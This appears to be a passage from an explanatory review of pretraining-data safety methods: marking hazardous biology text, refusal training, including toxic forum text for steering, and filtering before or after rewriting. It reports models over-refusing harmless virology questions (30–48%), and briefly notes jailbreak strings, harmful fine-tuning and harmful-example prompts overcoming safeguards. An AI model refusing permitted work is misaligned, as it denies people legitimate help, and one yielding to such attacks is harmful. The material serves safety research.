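The researchers started with finished assistants of 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. They continued next-token training on general text and 5,000 biology papers, with about 40% of the papers' sentences marked. They then fine-tuned the models on 2,000 hazardous questions with answers, placing the mark just before each answer. For 500 of these questions, they added a copy with no mark and a refusal in place of the answer. Users' questions arrive without the mark, so the model should refuse the hazardous ones.

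The table shows results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had to write its own answers. The harmless questions are about virology, a subject close to the hazardous material. The third column shows how many replies to hazardous questions contained actionable details, according to at least one of three judge models.

| Method | Hazardous questions refused | Replies with usable hazardous detail | Harmless questions refused | Harmless questions correct |
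|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 0.5% | 45.0% | 0.0% | 34.3% |
| Marking | 87.9% | 6.9% | 30.1% | 29.5% |
| Refusal training alone | 94.7% | 3.5% | 48.2% | 21.7% |
| RMU | 0.4% | 13.8% | 0.0% | 24.7% |

Refusal training still worked after marking, and the combination was more selective than refusal training alone. However, the marked model's replies contained somewhat more hazardous detail, and it still refused almost a third of the harmless questions. These figures come from one run per method. The RMU model rarely refused and mostly gave wrong answers, some of which still contained usable information.

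Another experiment supports the idea that retaining hazardous knowledge makes a model's refusals more selective. Lee and colleagues varied the share of correct answers in the marked fine-tuning data from 30% to 100%. Across 24 runs, models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to be better at refusing hazardous questions without refusing harmless ones (rank correlation 0.54).

Marking the papers also raised a combined score for safety and usefulness on multiple-choice questions, from 0.70 when only the fine-tuning data contained marks to 0.83. The best share of sentences to mark was about 40% for multiple choice and 65% for written answers. Marking the papers made less difference with written answers. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuning data, where a written answer conveys hazardous content that a single letter does not.

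Marking leaves the hazardous knowledge in the model's parameters, so the provider must keep control of both the model and the mark. This makes it insufficient for a model that anyone can download. The method is also untested with marks present from the start of pretraining. A mark may not confine an answer completely. Related phrases partly brought back the unwanted behaviour in the inoculation experiments on mid-training, which used a similar token.

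### The case for keeping toxic text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) go further in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* and argue for deliberately including some harmful text. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter OLMo models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts, varying the forum's share from zero to 25%.

They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxic text. The table shows average toxicity scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, for replies to one set of prompts.

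| Method after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% forum text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The forum text made the base model more toxic, but also made its toxicity easier to reduce. Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more toxic examples represents toxicity more separately from other concepts, so steering does less damage to the rest of the model's behavior. In support of this, simple classifiers detected toxic text more accurately from the internal activity of a model trained with forum text. Steering gave the best results when forum text made up about 10% of the training data.

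Strong steering made the model pretrained with forum text noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, but weak steering had little effect on this. The evidence on harmful requests is more modest. When attacked with strings of apparent nonsense, strongly steered models complied 38.5% of the time if their pretraining data included forum text and 46% if it didn't. Unsteered models complied about 80% of the time either way.

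### Declining a request and lacking the knowledge

The studies measure different things, which may explain why these results, and the higher attack success rate that Maini and colleagues found after training only on safe pages, seem to conflict with the case for filtering. Li and colleagues measured whether a model produces toxic language, and Maini and colleagues measured whether it complies with harmful requests. A model can do either without rare technical knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues measured whether a model holds particular facts, which it may have learned from a few documents.

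O'Brien and colleagues proposed this distinction and tested it on two of Maini and colleagues' models. The model with filtered pretraining data was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than the unfiltered one. It was also much more vulnerable to prompts that included examples of harmful replies, because removing harmful text had not taught it to decline. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a related result for AI conduct. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems helped more than only removing discussion of badly behaved ones.

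The distinction also helps reconcile the results on refusal training. Rathi and Radford's model refused more reliably without medical knowledge, whereas Lee and colleagues' models refused more selectively when they knew more. In the medical experiment, the questions to refuse were on the subject of the removed text, and the questions to answer were on subjects that had been retained. In the marking experiment, both kinds of question came from a single field, so the model needed some knowledge of that field to tell them apart.

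Instruction formatting can affect both what a model learns and how readily it answers. A hazardous question with a helpful answer gives the model a fact and an example of complying. A prose article might give it the same fact without the example. A refusal dialogue gives it an example of declining, and possibly the fact too if the request reveals it. A model that learned a fact from helpful answers might therefore give it out more readily than one that learned it equally well from other text. None of these experiments separates the two effects.

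A developer could filter out the hazardous answers and still include refusals, as long as the refused requests contain no hazardous facts. The developer has little reason to keep the diagnosis in a private record like Renwick's. Dual-use science is a harder case, because the same knowledge may be useful to a vaccine researcher.

### Filtering before or after rewriting

A filter that works on web pages may not work on questions and answers. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, by Chen, Tucker and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025), provides the closest evidence. They tested filters for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best filter lowered the model's accuracy on the WMDP benchmark from 33.7% to 30.8%, removing a third of its advantage over guessing.

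To compare classifiers, they had a language model answer harmful and harmless exam questions, then checked which answers each classifier flagged. A large model with written instructions did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, while a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. F1 combines the share of harmful texts a classifier finds with the share of its warnings that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. But on real pretraining documents, the small classifier worked better alone. A filter that added the large one as a second step slightly raised the model's WMDP score.

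Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents differ too much from the generated answers. If so, a classifier that does well on web pages might also do worse on generated answers. However, this test did not isolate the effect of format, because the two sets of text also differed in content and authorship.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prepare their classifier for different formats by having a language model rewrite each hazardous paper in the classifier's training data as a lecture, an exam and an article. Comparing the classifier's accuracy on the original papers and on the exam versions would directly test whether format matters.

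Their filters made some mistakes on the instruction data in the mid-training mix. Most of the documents removed from StackExchange were probably harmless, including a question about making software harder to reverse-engineer. In the Flan collection, the filter removed some translation exercises that mentioned drought monitoring. The researchers suggest that translation tasks confused the classifier because it was trained only on English.

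Short question-answer pairs could cause the opposite mistake. A long page with six suspicious terms would meet the filter's threshold of two, but if a pipeline split the page into several pairs, some might contain only one term and pass the filter. Filtering the page before rewriting it prevents this, gives the classifier more context, and keeps the developer from rewriting text only to delete it.

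Rewriting can also create hazardous text from a page that the filter was right to keep. In the invented world of drugs and side effects, for example, a rewriting model could easily turn a permitted statement about a drug's effect into a forbidden one by writing a question about what causes that effect. It might also add a dangerous detail from its own knowledge. Only a filter that runs after rewriting can catch these changes.

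The safest approach is therefore to filter both before and after. Suppose a filter misses 10% of hazardous texts, and each hazardous page would produce three hazardous pairs. If the developer filters only the pages, 10% of the hazardous pages reach the rewriting model. If the developer filters only the pairs and the misses are independent, at least one pair gets through for

$$1 - 0.9^3 \approx 27\%$$

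of the pages. With both filters, the figure falls to about 2.7%. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because a subject that confuses the first filter may also confuse the second. If the second filter flags a pair, the developer should also check the source page, which may still be in the training data.

Token filtering would affect each format differently. In Renwick's prose record, it could remove the diagnosis and leave the date and the doctor's name. In a question-answer pair, the diagnosis is the whole answer, so removing it would leave only the question, with no answer for the model to learn. But if the classifier missed those few tokens, the model would train directly on the answer to a question that a stranger might ask.

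A developer who prefers marking should add or renew the marks after rewriting, since a rewriting model may drop them or attach them to the wrong sentence. Each hazardous answer would need its own mark, because the pipeline may separate it from the passage that showed why it was dangerous.
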